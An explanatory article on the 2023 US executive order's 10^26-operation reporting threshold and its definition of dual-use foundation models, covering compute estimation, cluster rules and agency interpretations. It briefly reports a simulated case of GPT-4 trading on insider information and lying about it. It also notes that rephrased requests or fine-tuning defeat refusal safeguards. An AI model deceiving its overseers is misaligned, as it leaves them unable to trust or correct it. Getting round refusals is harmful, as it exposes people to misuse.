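# The 10^26-operation threshold and the definition of dual-use foundation models in the 2023 US executive order on AI

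## What the 2023 order required and how training operations are counted

Executive Order 14110 was a directive on artificial intelligence that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Donald Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. Congress does not vote on it, but it can draw only on powers that the Constitution or existing statutes already give the president, and a later president can cancel it with a signature. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), as the order was titled, filled 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and covered subjects including civil rights, privacy, jobs and the government's own use of AI. Section 4.2, a short passage, dealt with the largest AI models.

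Under section 4.2, companies had to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models". A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots. Dual-use models were, roughly, those large enough, general enough and good enough at dangerous tasks to threaten national security. Because that is hard to establish before a model exists, the order also set a numerical threshold. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros) "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. An operation is one arithmetic step in a computer, and the total number used to train a model is its training compute. Commerce never replaced these interim thresholds while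 the order stood.

### What companies had to report

The first half of the duty, in section 4.2(a)(i), applied to companies developing potential dual-use foundation models or showing an intent to develop them. They had to keep the government informed of their current and planned training activities and of the physical and digital protections around the training process. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and how the weights were protected. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Finally, companies had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system behave in harmful or unexpected ways, and describe what they had done in response.

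Those test results were supposed to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, which had 270 days to write it. Until then, the Federal Register text required companies to send the results of any red-teaming they had already done on four subjects: help for non-state actors with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, a model's use of software and other tools to affect online or physical events, and the chance that a model could copy or spread itself. The wording covers tests "that the company has conducted", so a company that had run none had no results to send.

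The second half, section 4.2(a)(ii), required any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. This applied even if no one intended to train a reportable model on the cluster.

Section 4.2(a) did not require companies to get a licence, observe a waiting period or have their models pass a test, and it gave Commerce no power to stop a training run or a release. A company that reported doing no testing and keeping its weights on a poorly guarded server would still have met this duty. Summaries sometimes describe the order as stricter than it was. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI, is one of the fullest defences of compute thresholds. In the introduction, Heim and Koessler write that the order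 obliged companies to conduct red-teaming and secure their weights. In the executive summary, they keep closer to the order's text, writing that companies had to notify the government, report on their security measures and share their test results.

The legal basis helps explain why the duty took this form. Biden relied on the part of the Defense Production Act of 1950 that lets the president gather information from industry to judge whether American companies can support the national defence. That power does not extend to forbidding a product, but companies must answer the government's questions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that carried out the reporting requirement, says answering is compulsory on its page for another industry survey under the same section of the Act.

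It also meant that BIS had to justify the reports in terms of military supply. In its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), BIS argued that makers of aircraft, sensors and security software would need to build these models into their products to stay competitive, so the government needed to know how many companies were developing them, whether they were reliable enough for uses where an accident could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. BIS then raised the concern that most readers would associate with the order, that foreign adversaries or non-state actors might use the models to develop weapons. When it announced the proposal, BIS called the information vital for ensuring that the technology met "stringent standards for safety and reliability". The proposal set no such standards, and the reports would at most have helped officials decide whether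 to set them.

Section 4.2(c), on cloud computing, also used the 10^26 figure. Biden told Commerce to propose regulations under which American cloud providers, rather than model developers, would have to report any foreign customer training a large model that could be used for malicious hacking. Under the interim test, a model met this description if its training used more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster above the order's size threshold. Biden based this provision on emergency economic powers rather than the Defense Production Act.

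### The survey, the proposed rule and the revocation

The order gave Commerce 90 days to impose the reporting duty, which put the deadline at 28 January 2024. On 26 January, BIS issued a mandatory survey to companies that it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The answers are confidential under the Defense Production Act unless the president determines that withholding them would harm the national defence. This is one reason why methods for estimating training compute matter, since outsiders need them to work out which models passed the threshold.

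The order called for continuing reports, so on 11 September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register and invited comments for a month. Anyone covered would email BIS each quarter if they had carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within the next six months. These notices would be due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, and could be brief. BIS would reply with detailed questions on the subjects listed in the order, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to answer any further questions.

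Under the proposal, a company that had reported an activity and had nothing more to declare would have had to confirm this every quarter for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop reporting. The proposal applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organisations under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. Its definition of a company included universities and research centres. BIS expected very few reports. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the model and cluster thresholds, and that the paperwork would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year.

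The reporting rule never came into force under the order. AGORA, a public tracker of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in November 2024 in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Two months later, on his first day in office, Trump revoked the order along with dozens of other Biden directives. The law firm Quarles counts 78 revoked directives in *2023 AI Safety Executive Order Revoked and What Lies Ahead for AI*. It suggests that Trump revoked this one because of competition with China, since some in the industry feared that the obligations would slow American companies down. Another order that month, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, directed officials to review all agency actions taken under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that were obstacles to the new policy.

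Revoking the order did not quite end the proposal, which also cited the Defense Production Act, a law still in force. *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reports that the agency's spring 2025 agenda still listed the reporting rule under "Final Rule Stage", months after the revocation. An entry can stay on such a list simply because nobody has removed it, so this is weak evidence that the proposal was still active. The regulations are better evidence. BIS had proposed adding a section 702.7 to its rules on industrial surveys, but those rules still ended at section 702.6 on 20 July 2026, according to eCFR's *Title 15*, part of the government's continuously updated edition of its regulations.

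### Operations and operations per second

Section 3 of the order defines a floating-point operation (usually abbreviated FLOP) as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Floating-point numbers work like scientific notation, such as 6.02 × 10^23. The computer stores a fixed number of digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point, so it can represent very large and very small values in little space. An integer operation is the same kind of step on whole numbers only.

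The order does not explain why it counts both integer and floating-point operations, but the likely reason is to cover future training methods. Heim and Koessler point out that nearly all AI training now uses floating-point arithmetic, but that this could change. A threshold in floating-point operations alone would not cover a model trained with integer arithmetic, even if it was just as capable. The order also counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers counts as one operation, as does multiplying two 32-bit numbers, although the second takes far more circuitry. Chips usually perform more operations per second at lower precision, so a developer who switches to lower precision can reach 10^26 sooner on the same machines.

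FLOP measures a total, like miles, and FLOP/s measures a speed, like miles per hour. The two are often confused, partly because writers use "FLOPs" for both. The order's model threshold is a total of 10^26 operations, while its cluster threshold is a speed of 10^20 operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, a chip widely used for AI training from 2020, which can perform up to 312 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations per second. At full speed, one A100 completes about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A cluster at the threshold speed would do the same work in about two seconds, even though the two figures look similar. A single A100 would need roughly 10,000 years to reach 10^26 operations.

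### Two ways to estimate training compute

People estimate the number of operations used to train a model, either from the size of the model and its training data or from the hardware and how long it ran.

The first method starts from what happens when a language model trains. The model reads text in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, nearly every parameter (the learned numbers, including the weights) takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction. That is two operations per parameter. The computer then works backwards from the error in the prediction to see how each parameter should change. This backward pass costs about twice as much, because at each layer the computer has to work out how the error depends on the parameters and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can pass the correction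 further back. That adds four more operations and gives the standard rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just under the order's threshold. A model half that size would reach the same total with twice the text. This estimate leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows when the model reads long passages. For "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for any given token, the calculation should include only the parameters in use, which can be a small fraction of the whole.

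The second method ignores the model and looks at the machines:

training compute ≈ number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100 per cent because chips wait for data from memory or from one another, and because parts fail. Suppose a cluster can theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second and runs at 30 per cent utilisation. It performs 3 × 10^19 useful operations per second and reaches 10^26 after 3.3 million seconds, or about 39 days. At 40 per cent it would take 29 days. An outsider who misjudges utilisation will misjudge the total number of operations in the same proportion.

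A developer knows its model's parameter count and the number of training tokens before training starts, so it can estimate in advance whether a run will pass the threshold. This matters because the order's requirements covered planned runs. A cloud provider may know nothing about the model, but it can estimate operations from how many chips a customer rented and for how long. According to Heim and Koessler, two of the main advantages of training compute as a regulatory measure are that developers can estimate it early and that outsiders can check it without seeing any trade secrets.

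The two answers can differ, however, because engineers often discard intermediate results during training to save memory, then recompute them when the backward pass needs them. If they recompute everything, each parameter takes part in eight operations per token instead of six. A run that comes to 8 × 10^25 operations by the rule of thumb would then execute about 1.07 × 10^26 on the chips, so whether it exceeds the threshold depends on which count is used. The order refers to the "quantity of computing power" used in training, which suggests counting what the chips did, but neither the order nor the proposed rule settles the question.

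Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard method for counting training operations and that this could be awkward in a legal setting. They recommend calculating the count from the model's design, and add that the details are not critical because the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, a one-third difference between two counts equals about two and a half months of growth. That will rarely matter to a government that wants to know who is training the largest models, but it matters more to a company whose run is close to the threshold and whose lawyers have to decide whether to report it.

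### What the proposed rule settled and what it left open

BIS did settle how to count the step that makes up most of the work of training, which is multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. The Federal Register notice writes this as D = A × B + C. It could count as one operation, since chips often do the multiplication and addition together, or as three on a literal reading of the order, whose definition includes assignments, such as storing the answer in D. BIS chose two, in line with industry practice. Counting it as one would have effectively doubled the threshold, because the 6 in the rule of thumb assumes that a multiplication and an addition count separately. The example model above would then have come to about 5 × 10^25 operations, and its developer could have doubled the training data before having to report.

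BIS also defined training broadly, as any process by which a model "learns from data using computing power". It specifically included pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and fine-tuning, the later and usually much shorter stage that shapes how the model behaves. Its example of fine-tuning was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer.

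Heim and Koessler think that a count should stop at pre-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance measures only pre-training. Fine-tuning typically adds about one per cent to the total, and 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Many downstream developers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so someone would have to keep measuring. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Including fine-tuning in the count would barely reflect such gains if they can come from one per cent more operations. The argument that fine-tuning adds little compute is weaker now, because developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning. For a model with a long reinforcement learning stage, including that stage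 in the count could push the total past 10^26 operations.

The order applied to any *model* trained with more than 10^26 operations, whereas the proposed rule applied to any training *run* above that figure. If a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and, some months later, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the model's total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the order's threshold. But the company has carried out a run of that size only if the two stages count as one run, and the definition leaves this unclear because it treats "training" and "training run" as the same thing.

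The new wording does seem to give a more sensible result in another case. Suppose a small firm takes a model that someone else trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with very little compute. Read literally, the order seems to cover the firm's version, since it was trained with more than 10^26 operations in all. Under the proposed rule, the firm's own run falls far below the threshold, so the firm has nothing to report.

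Synthetic data is text or other material that one model produces for training another. Producing it takes inference compute, the operations used when a trained model is run. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 500 billion parameters that writes 10 trillion tokens uses about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. On the plain meaning of the proposed definition, these operations would not count, because a model is not learning from data while it writes text. By contrast, the preamble to the European Union's AI Act, which has its own compute threshold, expressly includes "synthetic data generation and fine-tuning" in the total, in a passage that Heim and Koessler quote.

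Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference. The model writes many attempts at a task, a person or program scores them, and the computer adjusts the parameters based on the scores. Producing the attempts is inference, but it happens inside the training process and has no other purpose. If a developer has a model write ten attempts and trains on only one of them, the writing takes about 20 operations per parameter for each token kept, while the learning takes six. A count that left out the attempts would miss most of the computation. The proposed definition is probably broad enough to include them, though BIS did not address the point. It also did not say how to count failed runs, or the operations that went into a stronger "teacher" model when a smaller one learns from its outputs. BIS had asked for comments on its thresholds and could have settled such questions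 in a final rule.

### The threshold for computing clusters

Under the order's interim test, a cluster's machines had to be in a single data centre, be connected directly or through other machines by network links of more than 100 gigabits per second, and have a combined theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. The test included link speed because training a large model on many chips requires constantly sending intermediate results between them. Machines on slow links may therefore be of little use for such training, even if their total speed is enormous.

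The speed figure fits the model threshold fairly well. Such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or under 12 days, at full speed, and in the 39 days worked out above at 30 per cent utilisation. The test therefore covers those who could train a reportable model in a month or two, but not everyone who could train one. A cluster half that size would take 77 days at the same utilisation, and its owner would have to report the model but not the cluster.

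In September 2024 BIS proposed to change every part of the test except the computing speed. The Federal Register notice would have raised the networking threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, exempting clusters with slower links. But it would also have dropped the condition that the machines share a single data centre, so a company could not have avoided reporting by spreading a cluster over several sites if the links between them were fast enough.

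BIS also specified that the speed be measured "without sparsity". Some chips can skip part of the arithmetic when enough of the numbers are zero, and manufacturers tend to advertise the resulting higher speed, although ordinary training seldom achieves it. For the A100, the advertised speed with sparsity is 624 trillion operations per second, double the speed without it. The order did not specify which figure to use, so an owner of A100s might have reached the threshold with either about 160,000 chips or about 320,000. Under the proposed wording, it would have taken about 320,000.

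## How the order defined a dual-use foundation model

The thresholds of 10^26 and 10^23 operations were placeholders. The reporting duty in Biden's order applied to dual-use foundation models, which section 3(k) defines without mentioning training compute. A model must meet all five conditions in the definition. It must be trained on broad data, generally use self-supervision (learning without human labels), contain at least tens of billions of parameters, and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. It must also show "high levels of performance" at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health and safety, or be easy to modify so that it does.

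Two Commerce Department agencies had to work with this definition, and their documents are the best evidence of how officials read it. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) is draft guidance for developers on preventing deliberate misuse. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) is a report to the president on models whose weights anyone can download. NTIA, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy.

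### Broad data, size and range of use

The order does not define "broad data." The term usually means the mixture of web pages, books, articles and computer code used to train language models. A model trained only on chess games does not meet this part of the definition. One trained half on general text and half on chemistry papers probably does, though the order sets no required proportion of general text.

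In self-supervised training, the correct answers come from the data itself. Older methods often needed people to label each example, such as by marking a photograph "cat" or "dog". A self-supervised language model predicts the next piece of a text, and training compares its prediction with the actual text, so it can learn from trillions of words that nobody has labelled. Developers nearly always add later stages that work differently, such as training on people's ratings of answers. Without the word "generally" in the order's definition, a company could have argued that such a stage excluded its model.

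The order's minimum of "at least tens of billions" of parameters is ambiguous. The plural suggests 20 billion or more, but NTIA took the minimum to be 10 billion. The order also doesn't specify whether to count all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model or only those in use. NTIA called Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, a dual-use foundation model. It has about 47 billion parameters in total and uses about 13 billion at a time, so both counts meet a minimum of 10 billion, but only the total meets a minimum of 20 billion.

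The requirement of a "wide range of contexts" excludes specialised models, such as one that only predicts the shapes of proteins. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, their comments on NIST's draft of the same name, Schuett, Williams and colleagues estimated that developers had publicly released at least 180 self-supervised models with tens of billions of parameters, or about 120 excluding narrowly applicable ones. In September 2024, by contrast, BIS wrote in the Federal Register that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The conditions on data, size and range of use therefore describe a large and fairly ordinary class of models, and only the condition about dangerous tasks could narrow it to the few that worried the government.

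### Performance at dangerous tasks

The order's list of things at risk, "security, national economic security, national public health or safety", repeats a phrase from the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which defines infrastructure as critical if its loss would have a "debilitating impact" on those things. Section 3(k) of the order requires only a "serious risk" to them, and the order does not explain how likely or how large a harm has to be to count as serious.

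The wording of section 3(k) attaches the risk to the tasks rather than to the model. Read literally, the definition covers a model that is good at a dangerous task but adds little to the danger, perhaps because a search engine would turn up the same instructions. It would not cover that model if the test were how much risk the model adds. The order's three examples of dangerous tasks help only a little in deciding between these readings.

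The first example is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. "Lowering" implies a comparison with the help already available from other sources. The example also covers every stage from design to use, and a model may help with only some of them. NTIA pointed out that information may not be the highest barrier, because producing the pathogen or chemical still takes expertise and laboratory equipment. A model could therefore explain correctly how a weapon works without making it much easier for a beginner to obtain one.

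The second is enabling "powerful offensive cyber operations" by automatically discovering and exploiting software flaws across a wide range of targets. Exploiting a flaw means using it to gain access or cause damage. This example doesn't cover a model that only writes convincing fraudulent emails, because that model finds no flaws in software. Yet NTIA thought that such emails, and other ways of tricking people, might be where open models helped attackers most in the near term.

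The third example is permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation. The weapons and hacking examples are about people misusing a model, but this one can also cover a model that misleads the people in charge of it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives an example from November 2023, when Apollo Research showed that OpenAI's GPT-4 could engage in insider trading and then lie about it without any instruction to do so. The demonstration took place in a simulation. It is debatable whether the model performed at a high level in evading oversight, since the researchers could see what it was doing.

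The words "such as" introduce the three examples, so other dangers count too. A model with an exceptional ability to manipulate financial markets could qualify as a risk to national economic security, though none of the examples resembles it. The four subjects on which companies had to send existing red-team results do not exactly match the examples, since they include a model's ability to copy or spread itself. An open list can cover dangers that nobody foresaw in 2023, but a company cannot rule its model out by checking it against the three examples alone.

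A model also qualifies if it "could be easily modified" to show the dangerous performance, but the order does not define "easily". According to NTIA, the ways to alter a finished model include fine-tuning it on new data, storing its weights at lower precision, removing some of them, and merging several models into one. These typically take far less skill, money and computing power than training a new model, but so does nearly any modification, so the comparison doesn't show which ones count as easy. Suppose that five specialists need a month and $50,000 to turn a chatbot into a competent hacking tool. That would be easy for a government or a criminal gang but not for a teenager, and the order does not specify whose effort counts.

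The condition also requires a judgement about modifications that may never have been made, so someone has to try them or make an informed guess about whether they would work. In comments to NTIA, the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, warned officials against stretching the term beyond the order's intended scope on the basis of "theoretical capabilities" (SIIA, 2024). The warning has some merit, because one can imagine a modification that would make almost any large model dangerous. But Biden did include abilities that a model has not shown, by writing "could be easily modified". The warning is therefore a better argument for requiring evidence that a modification is feasible than for counting only what a model already does.

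### Why safeguards did not take a model out of the definition

Under the last sentence of Section 3(k), a model meets the definition even if its developer provides it to users with technical safeguards meant to stop them from exploiting its "unsafe capabilities". The definition therefore treats a chatbot that could explain how to make a nerve agent, but refuses when asked, the same way as one that answers.

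This is because the safeguards developers commonly use, such as training a model to decline harmful requests or filtering certain questions and answers, usually leave the underlying knowledge intact. The second draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) called safeguards "often underdeveloped and brittle" and noted that models trained to refuse will often comply if someone rephrases the request or adds extra text. Someone who has the weights can also train the model to stop refusing.

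The definition covered a model even if it had safeguards. If safeguards had exempted a model, a company could have avoided the reporting requirements by adding a filter. The government would then have received no reports on the models whose security mattered most, because someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the filter.

The sentence on safeguards does not cover every safety measure a developer might take. NIST lists, for example, removing hazardous material such as biological sequence data from the training data. If this works, the model never acquires the dangerous ability that a safeguard would block, so it does not meet the definition unless someone can easily teach it what was left out.

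### How the term differs from its neighbours

Dual-use foundation models are a subset of foundation models. A foundation model in the ordinary sense need not be especially large or able to do anything dangerous. A small language model that a university trains to study grammar can be one.

"Frontier model" is a relative term. For its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the British government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" (quoted in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*). By that definition, last year's frontier model may not be one this year. Under the order's definition, a model that can help a beginner build a weapon remains a dual-use foundation model even after a dozen others have overtaken it. This difference matters because other models later gain the same abilities.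 Comments collected in NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* mostly put open models six months to a year and a half behind the best closed ones.

The European Union's AI Act has a category called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs to it if it has "high impact capabilities", which depend on how advanced the model is, not on whether it can do particular dangerous tasks. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A company can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The threshold is therefore part of the European definition, as evidence that a model meets it. The American order puts its definition, in section 3(k),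 and its threshold in separate places, and nothing in the text makes one evidence for the other.

"Dual-use" has an older meaning in export control, where it refers to goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools that can shape parts for cars or missiles. Governments list these items, and exporters may need a licence to send them abroad. The two meanings are easy to confuse because BIS runs the American licensing system for dual-use items and also ran the order's reporting system. The order did not add dual-use foundation models to any export control list, and its definition requires much more than a possible military use. For example, a translation model that is useful to an army is dual-use in the export sense but falls far short of the definition in section 3(k).

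### How the definition and the thresholds fitted together

Companies developing "potential" dual-use foundation models had to report to the government. The qualifier was necessary because the duty began when a company was still planning to train a model, before anyone could test what it would do. The word alone would have left each company to guess whether the duty applied, so section 4.2(b) applied it to "any model" above the interim thresholds.

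This passage probably means that the number replaced the definition for the time being, so that every model above it was reportable. It could also mean that both tests applied, so that the number only picked out the largest models among those that already met section 3(k). The reporting requirements support the second reading, because they were all about "dual-use foundation models", and a company that had none would have had little to report. But the words "any model" and the lower threshold of 10^23 favour the first. The lower threshold was for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, which are mostly too specialised to meet the definition, so it would have covered almost no models if the definition had applied as well.

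The preamble to BIS's 2024 proposal in the Federal Register applied both tests, describing the requirements as intended for dual-use foundation models that met the technical conditions. But the proposed regulation itself would have required a notice from anyone conducting "any AI model training run" of more than 10^26 operations. It used the definition only in the list of subjects for BIS's follow-up questions. A company whose model exceeded the threshold but did not meet the definition would therefore have had to email BIS, though it could have answered most of the follow-up questions by saying it had no dual-use foundation model. BIS could also have asked about any "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security".

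Companies did not have to report a model trained with fewer operations than the relevant threshold, even if it met every condition in section 3(k). On the more likely reading, therefore, the definition had no effect on which models companies had to report while the order was in force.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that only forecasts the weather. The model does not meet the definition, because its training data are narrow, it has one use, and it poses no threat. The company must still report it because it exceeds the 10^26-operation threshold. Now suppose the model is a general chatbot of the same size, and months of red-teaming find nothing alarming. It meets the definition's conditions on data, size and range of use but, as far as anyone can tell, not the one on dangerous tasks. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes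 that testers can show that a model has an ability far more easily than they can show that it lacks one. A report on the weather model would serve no purpose, but one on the chatbot seems reasonable, because the test results are the grounds for thinking it harmless and officials would want to see them.

A dangerous model can also fall below the threshold. By the rule of thumb, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, roughly an eleventh of the threshold. If that model could guide a beginner through making a chemical weapon, it would meet the definition, but its developer would have had nothing to report. More specialised tools can fall both outside the definition and below the threshold. The best-known example is MegaSyn, which generates candidate molecules for new drugs. When researchers set it to search for the most toxic molecules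 instead, it produced tens of thousands in under six hours, including known chemical warfare agents and new compounds predicted to be at least as deadly. MegaSyn is too narrow to be a foundation model, and its training took far fewer than 10^26 operations.

A capable model with seven billion parameters fails both tests too. It is below the floor of tens of billions, so it is not a dual-use foundation model whatever it can do. Training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. Reaching 10^26 would take about 2,400 trillion tokens, and nobody would train a model this small on that many. Small models have been improving quickly, in part because developers can train them on the outputs of larger ones. NTIA acknowledged in its 2024 report that many "highly capable" open models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. It added that better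 designs and training methods could make models below the floor as capable as older ones above it, and that the size needed for advanced abilities might keep falling. NTIA presented this as a limitation of its report, but the limitation came from section 3(k). A fixed parameter floor excludes a growing number of capable models each year, whereas the condition about dangerous tasks would at least have kept pace with what models can do.

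The last case is an open-weight model that refuses harmful requests until someone trains the refusals away. If the model already had a dangerous ability, it met the condition from the start, because safeguards do not count. If it lacked the ability but could gain it from a little extra training on specialised data, it also met the condition, because it could be "easily modified". If it had no dangerous ability and could not easily gain one, removing its refusals does not make it a dual-use foundation model.

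The threshold does not take into account whether a model's weights are public. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion parameters, took more than 10^25 operations to train but fewer than 10^26, so it was not reportable. It would not have been reportable if Meta had kept the weights private either. In section 4.6 of the order, which commissioned the NTIA report, Biden named "the removal of safeguards within the model" as a security risk of publishing weights, but he did not make openness part of the reporting test.

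### How NIST and NTIA used the definition

The definition, in section 3(k), had more practical effect outside the reporting system, where it set the scope of NIST's voluntary guidance. In the glossary of the first draft, NIST split the definition in two. A "foundation model" met the conditions on data, self-supervision, size and range of use, and a "dual-use foundation model" also met the condition on dangerous tasks. The distinction would have been helpful if NIST had kept to it, but the introduction uses "foundation models" as shorthand for the dual-use kind. In the second draft, NIST dropped the distinction and defined both terms identically, "for the purposes of these guidelines only".

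NIST used the open list of dangers to include harms unlike the order's examples. Both drafts address sexual abuse images of children and intimate images of real people made without their consent. However, the parameter floor excluded some of the models that people use to make these images. In a note to the first draft, NIST acknowledged that "some generative image models" are smaller, specialised models that people can misuse, and that the guidance did not cover them.

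NIST gave less attention to evasion of human control, one of the order's three examples, and left it largely unexplored. The first draft recast it as the risk that models will "aid deception and obfuscation", which describes people using a model to deceive. NIST then dropped it from the main examples of misuse in the introduction to the second draft. This follows from the guidance's focus on deliberate misuse, which does not include a model escaping its developer's control.

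The second draft, NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, also narrowed the question to the risk that a model adds. The wording of section 3(k) had left open whether only added risk counted. NIST published the draft in January 2025, the same month Trump revoked the order from which it took the term "dual-use foundation model". Comments stayed open until 15 March, almost two months after the revocation.

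NTIA used the term more loosely. It treated "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms, while noting that not every foundation model has dual-use capabilities. It called Mixtral 8x7B a dual-use foundation model, but also wrote that no current model, open or closed, helped people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons more than freely available information on the internet did. Mixtral might still have qualified because of its hacking abilities or what someone could modify it to do, but NTIA didn't argue this. It seems to have treated any large, general model as meeting the definition. NTIA published its finding about weapons in July 2024, and models have become far more capable since.

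The parameter floor also shaped NTIA's reasoning. The agency wanted to isolate the "marginal" risks and benefits of publishing a large model's weights, meaning those that would not exist otherwise. One condition was that a risk had to be greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technologies, including models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. If a model with nine billion parameters was as useful to a forger as one with 12 billion, the forgery risk did not count against the larger one. This comparison is sensible if small models are weak, but it makes large models look safer than they are if small ones are strong. NTIA made an exception for biological design tools, which it thought worth discussing at any size if they were capable enough. NTIA (2024) concluded that the government should monitor the risks and not mandate restrictions on open weights, because the evidence did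 not yet justify them, though it did not rule them out in future.

Critics complained that developers could not tell from the definition whether their models were covered. Schuett and colleagues wrote that anyone can check a model's size and training method, but that it may be unclear what counts as high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk. They thought that few if any existing models posed such risks, but worried that companies might, out of caution, follow demanding guidance for models that did not need it. In its comments on the first draft, SIIA complained that NIST presumed all dual-use models were alike.

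Schuett and colleagues thought some ambiguity in the definition was appropriate because experts were uncertain about which models were dangerous. They proposed that NIST identify the clear cases. It could state that image-only models were probably excluded because they lacked a wide range of uses, and that models were probably included if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations or reached set levels of performance in tests of dangerous abilities. They also suggested extending parts of the guidance to biological design tools that fell outside the definition.

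Schuett and colleagues' proposal to treat 10^26 operations as evidence that a model met the definition would have brought the American approach closer to the European one. It would not have helped identify dangerous models trained with fewer operations. For those, NIST would have needed to set levels of test performance, which Schuett and colleagues accepted might have to wait for a later version. NIST left the wording of section 3(k) unchanged in its second draft.

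## Why the threshold was set at 10^26 operations

The White House never published a derivation of the 10^26-operation figure. Officials said only that they wanted the threshold to exclude every model then in use and cover the next generation.

### The officials' aim and the distance from GPT-4

This explanation comes from unnamed officials. One told CIO Dive, a trade news site, in 2023 that the threshold "will not catch any system currently on the market", but began with "My understanding is", which suggests the official wasn't presenting a calculation. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, told Time magazine that an official at a briefing before the order's release had said the next generation of leading models would "likely" exceed the threshold (Henshall, *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, 2023).

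The most capable public model at the time was OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. OpenAI had not disclosed the model's training compute, so outsiders relied on leaks and estimates. In CNAS's commentary on the order's text, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), Scharre put the figure at around 2 × 10^25 operations. Henshall cited a similar estimate from Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. By these estimates, the threshold was about five times GPT-4's training compute.

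How soon a model would cross the threshold depended on how fast training compute was growing, and published estimates differed. Henshall, citing Epoch, wrote that the compute used to train AI models had doubled every six months for a decade. Scharre wrote that it was doubling roughly every ten months for large models. The two rates may describe different groups of models.

A fivefold increase takes about 2.3 doublings, which is 14 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower. If the count starts at GPT-4's release, the first model would have crossed the threshold in May 2024 at the faster rate or February 2025 at the slower. The count could also start at the signing of the order, since no larger model was publicly known by then, and the dates would be late December 2024 and October 2025. At the slower rate, Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 would have come before any finished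 model reached the threshold, although companies would have had to report runs they were planning.

The earliest of these dates was too early, at least for public models. In September 2024, *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, reported that no publicly available model yet met a California bill's threshold of 10^26 operations and a cost of at least $100 million, but that some companies had probably started building one that would.

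### Earlier proposals of the same number

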